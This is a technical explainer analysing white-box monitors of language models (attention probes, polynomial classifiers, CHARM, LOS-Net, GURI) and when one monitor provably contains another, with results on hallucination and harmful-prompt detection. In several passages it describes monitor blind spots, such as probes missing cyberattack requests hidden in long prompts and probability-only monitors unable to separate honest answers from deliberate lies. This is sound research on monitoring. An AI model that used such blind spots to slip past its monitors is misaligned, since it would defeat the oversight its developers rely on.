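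This is a worst-case guarantee, but for a fixed $\beta$ it weakens as texts get longer. Suppose one token scores 1 and all the others score 0, so the maximum is 1. With $\beta=5$, the probe outputs 0.94 for ten tokens, 0.13 for a thousand and 0.0015 for a hundred thousand. In the longer texts, the many small weights together outweigh the one large weight. To output 0.99, the probe needs a $\beta$ of about 11.5 for a thousand tokens and about 16.1 for a hundred thousand. The required $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a suitable probe exists for any length limit, but a $\beta$ large enough for short texts may be too small for long ones.

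Kramár and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in practice. Their attention probe missed 87.9% of cyberattack requests embedded in very long prompts when trained only on short prompts, but 1.3% when trained on both short and long ones. The function class therefore contained a good detector for long prompts, but training on short prompts did not produce it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests a "softmax probe", which is the attention probe with $q=\beta v$ and a fixed $\beta$, so the attention probe contains it exactly. The research group EleutherAI uses a variant of the attention probe with a learned preference for later or earlier positions. If the query is zero and the preference multiplies the weight by $e^{b}$ from each token to the next, the last token receives at least $1-e^{-b}$ of the total weight. At $b=5$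 that is more than 99%, whatever the sequence length. This variant can therefore approximate a probe that reads only the last token.

### Do attention probes beat the probes they contain?

EleutherAI trained probes on two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, using varied text classification tasks that were mostly unrelated to safety. On one group of datasets, probes with eight attention heads mostly beat mean probes, which average over tokens, but single-head probes had mixed results. On a second group, last-token probes did better than mean probes, and the eight-head probes were not clearly better than the last-token probes, which they contain as a limiting case.

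The optimiser also affected the comparison. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW and the simpler probes with L-BFGS. When the mean probes also used AdamW, they did worse, and the eight-head probes beat them every time on the first group of datasets. The mean probe's function class was the same under both optimisers, so part of the attention probe's apparent advantage in the AdamW comparison came from the optimiser. Even when both used AdamW, the single-head probe sometimes lost to the mean probe it contains.

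McKenzie and colleagues studied a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's reply could have serious consequences for someone. The probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B activations from synthetic conversations and tested on six datasets from other sources. The attention probe did best overall, but only slightly better than the softmax and mean probes. It led on the development data the researchers used to choose between designs, but the softmax probe did slightly better on the separate test data, even though its function class is smaller. The mean probe did best when training data were scarce.

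Last-token probes consistently performed badly, and maximum probes did too on most datasets. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, so a rule that uses only one or a few loses context. If that is right, the attention probe's ability to approximate the maximum helped little on this task.

Separate query and value vectors also mean that an attention probe can give little weight to an informative token. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the value vector gave the word "jammer" a high score, but the query vector put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

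*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports the least favourable result. Its diagnostic tests compared attention pooling with mean pooling on the same features, across six monitored models and two safety datasets. The attention probe was consistently worse by a large margin. Giving the rarer class more weight in training narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests that the attention probe was hard to train. It must learn which tokens to use as well as how to score them, and when one class is rare, it has few examples from which to learn which tokens matter.

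*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2025) uses "expressivity" in a different sense, defining it through the probability that two similar inputs produce outputs more than a set distance apart. The paper's upper bound on this probability shrinks with text length for averaging and grows with it for summing. The probability measures sensitivity, so a monitor that gave every text the same score would achieve the best possible value, zero. The bounds therefore don't show whether one monitor contains another. In the paper's experiments, no single pooling rule was best for all tasks, which agrees with the probe comparisons.

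### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A linear probe adds up separate contributions from the numbers in an activation. It cannot respond to a combination of two numbers beyond the sum of their separate effects. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms for such combinations. Their truncated polynomial classifier first averages the activations of a prompt into one vector $z$, then computes

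$$P_{n}(z)=w_0+w\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k .$$

The first two terms are a linear probe with a constant added. For a linear probe, scoring the averaged activations gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. The term with $k=2$ adds products of pairs of numbers in $z$, $k=3$ adds products of three, and so on up to the degree $n$. The vectors $u_{k,r}$ and numbers $\lambda_{k,r}$ are learned. Setting every $\lambda_{k,r}$ to zero, or stopping after the linear part, gives the linear probe exactly.

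The containment is strict. Suppose a prompt is harmful when two features of $z$ have the same sign and harmless when their signs differ. No linear probe can separate the harmful cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the harmless cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because in each pair the linear parts of the scores cancel out. The product $z_1z_2$ separates them, and the classifier can form it from two squares:

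$$z_1z_2=\tfrac14(z_1+z_2)^2-\tfrac14(z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

The classifier does not contain every polynomial of its degree. Each activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so a general quadratic term would need about 14.5 million distinct coefficients. Oldfield and colleagues use $R=64$ vectors per degree, or about 344,000 parameters, so their classifier cannot represent a quadratic term that needs more than 64 squares. It still contains the linear probe.

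### Does the trained linear probe survive?

Ordinary training does not favour the earlier monitors that an architecture contains. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this problem by building their classifier on an already trained linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues first fit the linear part alone and freeze it. They then train the quadratic term to reduce the remaining errors, freeze that too, and continue up to degree five. The finished classifier therefore contains the trained linear probe unchanged, and an operator who stops after the first two terms gets the same scores as before the higher terms were added. When they trained all the terms together instead, the shortened versions did not reliably work well.

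The full classifier preserves the linear probe's weights more reliably than its verdicts, because later terms can reverse the verdicts. Suppose the linear part gives a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of harm. If the later terms add −1.5, the total is −1.0, or 27%. At a threshold of 50%, the full classifier misses a prompt that the linear probe would have caught.

The procedure's one guarantee about performance is that, at each stage, the best possible new term cannot increase the training loss, because setting that term to zero would leave the loss unchanged. The optimiser may not find the best term, though, and there is no similar guarantee for new data. Oldfield and colleagues report that performance often fails to improve steadily as they evaluate more terms.

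The polynomial classifier can also be run as a cascade, which evaluates one degree at a time and stops once the estimated probability of harm is extreme enough. With cut-offs of 10% and 90%, a prompt that the linear part rates at 95% is classified as harmful immediately, and only uncertain prompts go on to the higher terms. The cascade often matched the full classifier's accuracy while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. However, the higher terms cannot correct the linear probe's confident mistakes, because the cascade stops before evaluating them.

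### How much accuracy the extra terms bring

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many adversarially written examples. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a monitor catches most harmful prompts and most of its alarms are correct. The comparison includes a bilinear probe, which uses only products of pairs, and an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's average test-set F1 over five training runs, at the layer where that probe did best on validation data.

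| Monitored model | Linear | Bilinear | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. These gains are small given how much larger the polynomial is. At another layer of Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe had 5,377 parameters and scored 86.86, while the polynomial had 1,381,889 parameters, 257 times as many, and scored 88.50. Gains were larger for some types of harm, such as prompts about individuals' private information, where the polynomial's accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher.

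The polynomial probe also sometimes scores lower than a probe its function class contains. At layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, the linear probe scored 84.47 and the polynomial 84.42, a negligible difference. In the table, the bilinear probe scored higher than the polynomial on the same model. Training froze the linear probe and fitted the quadratic term as an addition to it, so there was no trained bilinear probe to preserve.

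### The containments compared

In the table below, "every input" means that the bound applies separately to each input that meets the conditions.

| Monitor | What it contains | Exact or approximate | Where the bound applies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | Lookback ratios | Approximate | Every input | Length limits; no attention threshold |
| CHARM | LLM-Check's Attention Score | Approximate | Every input | Positive lower limit on attention scores; length limit for the summed score |
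| LOS-Net | Mean, minimum and maximum probability; Min-K%; Min-K%++ | Approximate | Average over volume, which says nothing about valid inputs | Limits on length and vocabulary; probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Attention probe | Mean-pooled linear probe | Exact | Every input | Zero query |
| Attention probe | Softmax probe | Exact | Every input | Query proportional to the value vector |
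| Attention probe | Maximum of linear token scores | Approximate | Every input | Length limit; large query |
| Attention probe with position preference | Last-token linear probe | Approximate | Every input | Bounded token scores; strong preference for later tokens |
| Truncated polynomial classifier | Mean-pooled linear probe | Exact | Every input | Higher terms zero or not evaluated |
| Truncated polynomial classifier | Bilinear probe | Exact | Every input | At most $R$ squares; other terms zero |

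## Does the proof cover the monitor that was trained?

A containment proof applies to a particular configuration of a network, and researchers may train a different one. Frasca and colleagues proved that CHARM contains Lookback Lens when the network sums its messages and keeps every edge, but the network they trained does neither. The trained CHARM cannot reproduce Lookback Lens, although it is the better detector on the datasets it was trained for.

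The table lists the differences for Llama-2-7B.

| Design choice | CHARM in the proof | CHARM as trained | Effect on containing Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging of messages | Sum | Average | None without a threshold |
| Edges between prompt tokens | Kept | Removed | None |
| Hidden width | At least 2,050 for messages | 32, 64 or 128 | Too narrow for the published construction |
| Attention threshold | 0 | 0.05 | Breaks the containment |

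### Changes that do little harm

Averaging looks like a serious loss because it discards the number of messages, which the version of the Lookback ratio with self-attention needs. Without a threshold, however, the network can recover the count. A head's attention scores sum to 1, so a token with self-attention $a$ gives its $i$ earlier tokens an average score of $(1-a)/i$. The update network receives both this average and $a$, which determine

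$$i=\frac{1-a}{\text{average score}} .$$

In the worked example for Proposition 1, a token gave its four predecessors weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and itself 0.4. The predecessors' weights sum to 0.6 and average 0.15, and dividing the sum by the average gives 4, the number of predecessors. Half of the messages have the response mark, so two of the earlier tokens are response tokens. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

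The division becomes unstable when a token attends almost entirely to itself. But then almost no attention is left for the prompt, so the ratio is close to zero whatever the count is. The ratio is therefore still a continuous function of the averaged messages if length is limited, and the universal approximation theorem applies.

Frasca and colleagues removed the edges between prompt tokens to save computation. Lookback Lens scores only response tokens, and all the edges into those remain. But the removal does limit what else CHARM can compute. Prompt tokens no longer receive messages, so two with the same node features stay identical however many rounds the network runs. A second round can therefore no longer reveal the order of the attention scores on such tokens.

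The hidden width is a more practical limit. In the published construction, a width of 128 has room for only 63 of the 1,024 heads. A given Lookback Lens detector ends in a single weighted sum, so a network this narrow might still match it, but the proof does not show this. A designer could also avoid this limit by choosing a wider network.

The proof for LLM-Check fits the trained configuration better. The threshold applies only to edges, which the Attention Score doesn't use, and for whole responses the trained CHARM pools tokens by averaging, which suits the averaged score. But approximating the score "to any desired precision" requires a network that can keep growing, and a trained monitor has a fixed size. For example, suppose a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units approximates the logarithm for the 32 heads of one layer. Each head then gets four units, which approximate its logarithm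 with four straight pieces, and between one millionth and 1 the best such approximation is off by up to 0.65.

### Why the threshold breaks the containment

In the earlier example, where a threshold made two traces identical, the token lost every edge. The failure also occurs when the strongest edges survive.

Take one head and a response token that comes after 1,000 prompt tokens and 104 earlier response tokens. Four of those response tokens get attention of 0.125 each, and the token gives itself practically none. The other half of its attention goes to one of two places:

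- In case A, it is spread evenly over the prompt, at 0.0005 per token.
- In case B, it is spread evenly over the other 100 response tokens, at 0.005 per token.

In case A, the prompt average is 0.0005 and the response average is 0.5/104, or about 0.0048, so the Lookback ratio is about 0.094. In case B, the prompt average is 0, so the ratio is 0. A threshold of 0.05 sets all the small scores to zero in both cases and leaves the same four scores of 0.125. If the other heads and tokens also match, the two graphs are identical, and CHARM gives them the same output whatever its weights, width or number of rounds.

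Going back to summation would not help. The network could then detect that half of the attention is missing, but not whether that half went to the prompt or the response. The version of CHARM that uses activations might distinguish the two cases, but the proof doesn't rely on activations.

These deletions are typical. At most 19 of a token's scores in one head can exceed 0.05, because 20 such scores would add up to more than 1. In the example, the threshold therefore deletes at least 1,085 of the 1,104 scores, whatever the attention pattern.

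Lowering the threshold doesn't restore the guarantee, because deleting edges also removes information about the prompt's length. Suppose the first token of a response gives ten prompt tokens 0.06 attention each and itself 0.4. If the prompt has only those ten tokens, the ratio is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or 0.13. If it has another 990 tokens that get almost no attention from any head, the prompt average falls to 0.0006 and the ratio to 0.0015. With any positive threshold, CHARM can't distinguish these two cases if the attention scores for the extra tokens all fall below it.

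The blog post *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* says that CHARM "provably subsumes" detectors like Lookback Lens and LLM-Check, and that its graphs can lose most of their edges with no drop in accuracy. Each claim is true of some version of CHARM, but a version that removes edges with a positive threshold doesn't subsume Lookback Lens.

### What the lost guarantee costs

Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM with five thresholds on NQ, a set of questions that Llama-2-7B answered from a supplied document. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most hallucinated tokens with few false alarms.

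| Threshold | Edges removed | Memory (MB) | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 23 | 38.4 |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 60 | 41.0 |
| 0.05 | 90.6% | 104 | 40.3 |
| 0.01 | 64.5% | 363 | 40.3 |
| 0.001 | 2.6% | 1,177 | 40.1 |

AUPR varies by less than one point between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1, which is within the variation between training runs. Lookback Lens, with its regularisation tuned, scored 34.3 on the same data. CHARM scored higher than Lookback Lens even with more than 99% of its edges removed, when it could no longer compute that heuristic.

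The remaining edges still matter. When Frasca and colleagues removed the graph altogether and processed each token separately, AUROC on CNN, a set of news summaries, fell from 75.4% to 70.8%, below the 74.4% scored by Lookback Lens. So attention between tokens is useful for this task, and the strongest links seem to provide most of the benefit.

These results show that a monitor can lose a containment guarantee without losing accuracy, so the guarantee cannot explain CHARM's lead over Lookback Lens. They don't show that weak attention is uninformative. A wider network, or one that sums its messages, might have made better use of it, and there are no results for the configuration in the proof.

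### LOS-Net and the rest of the vocabulary

LOS-Net has a similar gap. In its proof, the network receives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The main results in the published version of the paper, *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026), use only the 1,000 largest probabilities at each step.

For most of the contained heuristics this makes no difference. Min-K% and the mean, minimum and maximum probability use only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text, and LOS-Net receives those separately. Min-K%++ also needs the rest of the distribution. It averages the lowest K% of the standardised scores

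$$z=\frac{\log p-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{v}p_v\,(\log p_v-\mu)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token in the text and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) points out, anyone with the model's full output can compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at no real extra cost. With only the largest probabilities, it is in general impossible.

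Suppose, for example, that a monitor receives the two largest probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, and the token in the text has probability 0.1. The remaining 0.4 could be spread over four tokens with 0.1 each, which gives $\mu$ = −1.50, $\sigma$ = 0.80 and a token score of −1.00. It could also be spread over 4,000 tokens with 0.0001 each, which gives $\mu$ = −4.26, $\sigma$ = 4.07 and a score of +0.48. The monitor's input, including the token's rank, is the same in both cases, but by its score the token is unusually unlikely in the first and fairly likely in the second.

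Keeping 1,000 probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the largest is 0.8001 and the other 999 are 0.0001 each, 0.1 is left for the rest of the vocabulary. A token with probability 0.0001 then scores −2.00 if 1,000 more tokens share that 0.1 equally, and −1.45 if 100,000 do.

How much this matters depends on the total probability of the tokens outside the top 1,000. If that total is 0.001, spread in some unknown way over 100,000 tokens, the uncertainty in $\mu$ is about 0.01. The uncertainty in $\sigma^2$ can reach 0.3, because squaring magnifies the large negative logarithms of rare tokens. That is enough to change the score noticeably where the model is confident and $\sigma$ is small.

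Experiments gave mixed results on whether the missing probabilities matter. For hallucination detection, Bar-Shalom and colleagues increased the number of probabilities from 10 to 1,000, and accuracy rose slightly or stayed about the same. On BookMIA, a contamination test built from book excerpts, LOS-Net with 1,000 probabilities beat Min-K%++ by 15 to 24 points of AUROC on all four language models. On WikiMIA, which uses short Wikipedia passages, 1,000 probabilities gave worse results in preliminary runs, so they switched to the full vocabulary, which the monitor in the proof also uses.

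An operator has no such choice with many commercial models. In early 2026, according to the blog post, OpenAI's interface returned at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step. No monitor restricted to that output can contain Min-K%++.

### Limits set by the inputs

Thresholds and truncated lists can both make two different traces identical before the network receives them, and a more expressive architecture cannot undo this. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) applies the argument to all monitors that read only probabilities, including the LOS-Net in the proof.

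Such a monitor receives the probabilities without the tokens they belong to. A model may be torn between "big" and "small", or between "big" and "huge", with exactly the same numbers. The first is uncertainty about the facts and the second is mostly about wording, so the risk of a false answer may differ. To put this formally, let $O$ be the full record of candidate tokens and their probabilities, and let $\pi(O)$ be the probabilities alone. If $\pi(O)=\pi(O')$ for two different records, then

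$$h(\pi(O))=h(\pi(O'))$$

for every deterministic monitor $h$. The universal approximation theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns functions of the input, and no function of $\pi(O)$ separates the two records.

Like the containment proofs, this argument also applies to safety monitors. If an honest answer and a deliberate lie have the same probability profile, a monitor that uses only probabilities cannot tell them apart, so its designer has to supply other data, such as the text or the activations.

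Goldshtein and colleagues' own monitor, GURI, adds the missing token identities. At each step it takes the ten most likely tokens and the token the model produced. It splits each token's text into pieces, using the same tokenizer for every monitored model, and each piece has a fixed random vector of 3,072 numbers. GURI averages these vectors and rescales the result to length 1 to get the token's identity code. A small trained network then combines each code with the token's probability into a single number, and a transformer of the same design as LOS-Net's turns the sequence of these numbers into a score for the answer.

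GURI can represent every function that a LOS-Net reading the same ten probabilities can represent. If GURI's small network puts zero weight on the identity codes and passes the probabilities through, it leaves exactly LOS-Net's input. The containment is strict because GURI can also separate the "small" and "huge" cases, which that LOS-Net cannot.

GURI's added capacity over LOS-Net comes from added information, unlike CHARM's over Lookback Lens, and the effect on accuracy was large. Across three open models and three question-answering datasets, mean AUROC rose from 72.09% for LOS-Net to 79.09% for GURI. GURI scored higher in all nine combinations, by 2.1 to 12.3 points. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose internal states are not public, the mean rose from 67.39% to 71.84%, although GURI scored slightly lower than LOS-Net on one of the three datasets, TriviaQA.

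The identities of the alternative tokens contributed most. Goldshtein and colleagues retrained GURI without the identity of the token the model produced, and it did at least as well as the full version in all nine combinations. With only the identity of the produced token, it did worse than the full version but better than LOS-Net. The codes for the tokens don't need to represent meaning. Vectors from a pretrained language model, which place related words near each other, gave lower scores than random vectors in every combination.

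Some of GURI's gain may come from recognising refusals rather than from detecting the model's uncertainty. An automatic rule labelled an answer as factual if it contained the reference answer as a string, and as a hallucination otherwise, so a refusal such as "I don't know" usually counted as a hallucination. A monitor that receives token identities can learn to recognise refusals by their wording, which is much harder from probabilities alone. Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge that the labels penalise appropriate refusals, but they do not measure how much this contributes to GURI's lead.

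GURI's inputs also leave out some information. Averaging the vectors of a token's pieces discards their order, so two strings made of the same pieces in a different order get the same code. Tokens below the top ten are also missing, unless the model produced them. In the experiments on open models, the researchers standardised each log probability with the mean and standard deviation over the full vocabulary, which gave the monitor some indirect information about the missing tokens. The GPT-4.1 interface doesn't provide those statistics, so the version of GURI tested there lacked that information.

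## Does a more expressive monitor overfit more?

GURI contains a LOS-Net that reads the same probabilities, and GURI usually detected hallucinations better than LOS-Net did. But enlarging a function class also adds functions that fit the training examples by chance. A monitor overfits when it relies on chance patterns that do not recur in new data.

### What containment says about error

Learning theory splits a trained monitor's error into three parts. Let the risk $R(f)$ be the average loss of monitor $f$ on new data from the same source as the training data, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or overconfident scores. Then

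$$R(\hat f)-R^{*}=\underbrace{R_F-R^{*}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\min})-R_F}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\min})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Here $R^{*}$ is the lowest risk that any function of the trace could reach, and $R_F$ is the lowest risk within the function class $F$. The function $f_{\min}$ is the member of $F$ with the lowest training loss, and $\hat f$ is the monitor that training actually produces.

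Approximation error depends only on the function class. Estimation error arises because the training set is a finite sample, so the function that fits it best is rarely the one that works best on new data. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may not reach the lowest training loss. Optimisation error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes gives a monitor that does better on new data.

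Containment limits only the approximation error. If a class $G$ contains $F$, then $R_G\le R_F$, because $G$ can match the best member of $F$. The inequality also holds for approximate containment if the error bound covers every input and small changes in the score cause only small changes in the loss. The inequality does not follow from LOS-Net's theorem, because the theorem's bound excludes the inputs that a language model can produce.

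Suppose the best conceivable monitor is wrong on 5% of new cases. A linear probe might add 5 percentage points of approximation error, 1 of estimation error and none of optimisation error, for an error rate of 11%. A larger network that contains the probe might add only 2 points of approximation error, but 6 of estimation error and 2 of optimisation error, for a higher error rate of 15%.

Enlarging a class of monitors, for example by adding terms to the polynomial classifier, cannot raise the lowest possible training loss, but it can raise the test loss. Suppose one feature of a trace predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and the other 10% of labels are flipped at random. A threshold on that feature is wrong about 10% of the time, both in training and on new traces. A more flexible monitor could instead copy the label of the most similar training trace. It makes no errors on the training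 set, because each training trace is most similar to itself. On a new trace, it is wrong when exactly one of the two labels, the copied one or the new one, was flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

### Counting what a class can fit

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how easily a class of monitors can fit chance patterns in the training data. A class shatters a set of texts if, for every way of labelling them harmful or harmless, some monitor in the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

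A monitor that flags a text when one number, such as a single head's Lookback ratio, falls below a threshold has VC dimension 1. It can give either label to a single text, but it cannot shatter two. If their ratios are 0.2 and 0.6, no threshold flags the text at 0.6 and passes the one at 0.2. A linear classifier with $d$ weights and a constant has VC dimension $d+1$, so one with a weight for each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads has VC dimension 1,025.

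A classical result links this number to overfitting. With $n$ independent training examples and a class of VC dimension $V$, the gap between training error and true error is, with high probability, at most roughly

$$\sqrt{V/n}$$

for every member of the class at once. This rough form leaves out a constant and a logarithm. With 1,000 examples, it gives about 0.03 for the single threshold and 1.01 for the linear classifier. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.01 rules nothing out. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the threshold needs 100 examples and the linear classifier 102,500.

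The difference is real even though the formula is rough. A linear classifier with 1,024 weights can fit any labels on 1,000 texts, even random ones, unless some of the texts' feature vectors are linear combinations of the others. A perfect training score would then be no evidence of the monitor's quality. Lookback Lens ends in a classifier of this kind, so a monitor with hand-made features can have enough weights to overfit.

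The bound also assumes independent examples, but the examples in monitor data often aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens in a response share a topic, a prompt and often the same mistake, so 100 labelled tokens from one response are not 100 independent examples. Chuang and colleagues split their data so that passages from one response could appear in both the training and test sets. Frasca and colleagues split the same data by whole responses instead. The first kind of split can inflate test scores most for flexible monitors, because they can recognise responses they were trained on.

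### Why the bound misleads for large networks

For a large network, $\sqrt{V/n}$ usually far exceeds 1. This doesn't mean the network will overfit, because the bound must hold for every data distribution and every member of the class, including members that training would never choose.

For example, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LOS-Net on the roughly 750 passages of WikiMIA-32, and each training run used three fifths of them, or about 450. Using LOS-Net's roughly one million parameters as a crude stand-in for its VC dimension gives a bound of about 47. Yet LOS-Net beat every hand-made score on all four language models they tested. On Llama-30B, its AUROC was 93.8%, against 84.5% for the best of the others.

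Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) study this question in *WL meet VC* for graph networks, the family that includes CHARM. They measure expressivity with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a 1968 procedure for telling graphs apart. The test gives every node a colour, then repeatedly recolours the nodes so that two nodes of the same colour get different colours if their neighbours' colours differ. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, the graphs are different.

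The test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours and the colours never diverge. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, a survey by Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2023), explains that standard graph networks cannot distinguish any graphs that this test cannot.

Morris and colleagues study graphs of limited size with yes-or-no node features. They prove that the VC dimension of wide enough graph networks with $L$ layers equals the number of these graphs that the test can tell apart in $L$ rounds. A graph network that is more expressive in this sense therefore has a weaker guarantee against overfitting.

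Their experiments show why the weaker guarantee can be a poor guide. They trained five-layer networks of different widths on Enzymes, a dataset of protein graphs in six classes.

| Width | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| 256 | 98.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 |
| 1,024 | 99.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |

The gap between training and test accuracy grew eightfold, as the theory suggests, but test accuracy also more than doubled because the narrow networks could not fit even the training data. An operator cares about test accuracy, so a large gap is no reason to prefer the narrow network. Morris and colleagues note that VC bounds do not explain how networks with more parameters than training examples behave.

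Their exact result does not transfer to CHARM because attention scores vary continuously. There is no limit to the number of traces CHARM could tell apart, so the theorem gives no finite figure.

### When extra expressivity helps

A finer theory has to take the data into account. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, do so through the margin, which measures how much room a classifier leaves between the two classes. Suppose that all the data fit in a ball of radius $r$, and that some flat boundary separates the classes with a distance of at least $\lambda$ to spare on each side. The VC dimension of classifiers that keep this margin is proportional to

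$$\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2},$$

however many features there are. A linear classifier on 1,024 features can therefore behave like a much smaller one if the classes are far apart.

An extra feature can help or hurt. Suppose a monitor has one feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for harmful texts and between −1 and −0.1 for harmless ones. Then the radius is $r=1$, the margin is $\lambda=0.1$ and the ratio is 100. Now add a feature that equals 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one. The radius grows to $\sqrt2$ and the margin to about 1, so the ratio falls to about 2. If the added feature is instead 1 or −1 at random in both classes, the radius still grows to $\sqrt2$ but the margin stays at 0.1, so the ratio doubles to 200. The function class grows in the same way in both cases, so containment alone doesn't determine whether the ratio rises or falls.

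Franks and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for graph features. An addition widens the margin if it increases the squared distance between every pair of graphs from different classes by more than it does for any pair from the same class. They also prove that for some data an addition shrinks the margin.

Added expressivity helps most when the original features cannot separate the classes. Franks and colleagues constructed datasets in which the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguishes every pair of graphs, yet no linear classifier on its colour counts separates the two classes. Classifiers based on the test, and an ordinary graph network, got at most 49% of new graphs right, no better than guessing. When each node was also labelled with whether it belongs to a particular small pattern, the same methods got 100% right.

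Results on real data were less consistent. On Proteins, another set of protein graphs, information about cycles of three to six nodes raised training accuracy from 79.9% to 92.1% but lowered test accuracy from 68.1% to 64.9%. The margin fell from 0.090 to 0.050, as the theory would suggest. On Enzymes, information about cycles of three and four nodes raised test accuracy from 34.1% to 40.6%, even though the margin fell slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020. The margin explains overfitting better than the size of the class does, but not fully.

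Large margins may also help explain why large networks overfit less than VC bounds allow. Franks and colleagues prove that, for linear graph networks and under some further assumptions, an idealised form of gradient descent converges to the solution with the largest margin. Training would then select a function that is less likely to overfit than many others in a large class. Whether this holds for nonlinear networks such as CHARM is an open question.

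### CHARM with and without activations

The CHARM experiments directly test whether a larger class does better on familiar data. Frasca and colleagues trained one version of CHARM on attention scores alone and another on attention scores plus the language model's activations at layer 24. The larger version passes the activations through an extra encoder and appends the encoder's output to the attention features. If the weights on that output are zero, the larger version can compute exactly what the smaller one does, as long as the rest of the network is the same size.

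The table gives AUROC on test data from the same dataset as the training data. The last column is for an ordinary linear probe on the layer-24 activations.

| Dataset | CHARM, attention only (%) | CHARM with activations (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 74.8 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| CNN | 75.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Movies | 80.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Winobias | 70.4 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Math | 76.5 | 80.8 | 77.7 |

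On CNN, CHARM scored 4.5 points lower with activations than without them. The standard deviation across three training runs was 0.2 points for each version, so an unlucky run is not a plausible explanation. On NQ and CNN, CHARM with activations scored slightly below the linear probe, even though CHARM also had the attention scores.

The same addition improved results by 7.4 points on Winobias and 4.3 points on Math. Using more activations improved the Math result further, and a version that reads layers 24, 28 and 32 together reached 82.7%.

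Frasca and colleagues hypothesize that attention may carry most of the useful signal on NQ and CNN, because these datasets contain contextual hallucinations, the kind that Lookback Lens aims to detect. The activations would then mainly give the network spurious correlations to fit. In the margin example's terms, activations would be a random feature on NQ and CNN and an informative one on Winobias and Math.

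That is plausible, but the monitors also differ in other ways. The NQ and CNN monitors score single tokens generated by Llama-2-7B, while the other three score whole responses from Mistral-7B. Either difference could matter as much as the type of hallucination.

The drop on CNN may not be overfitting either. Training scores would help settle this, but the paper reports only test scores. If CHARM with activations reached a lower training loss than the smaller version, its worse test score would suggest estimation error. If its training loss was higher, the optimiser failed to find a good enough solution, because the model could have matched the smaller version by ignoring the activations. In either case, a developer can compare the two versions on held-out data and keep the smaller one if it scores better.

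### How much of the lead is tuning?

The size of CHARM's lead over Lookback Lens depends on how carefully one fits the older monitor. Lookback Lens uses logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty doesn't change which functions the monitor can represent, but it steers training toward less extreme ones. Chuang and colleagues used a fixed penalty. Frasca and colleagues tested that original version and a tuned one that used the best of 12 penalties, chosen on validation data.

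| Monitor | NQ AUROC (%) | NQ AUPR (%) | CNN AUROC (%) | CNN AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original | 70.8 | 31.0 | 71.9 | 17.4 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 71.9 | 34.3 | 74.4 | 19.7 |
| CHARM, attention only | 74.8 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 22.7 |

Tuning a single number for Lookback Lens closed between about a quarter and 70% of its gap with CHARM, depending on the measure. On CNN, CHARM's lead in AUROC fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. The features and function class of Lookback Lens stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from expressivity. With 1,024 weights to fit, the original monitor was probably overfitting.

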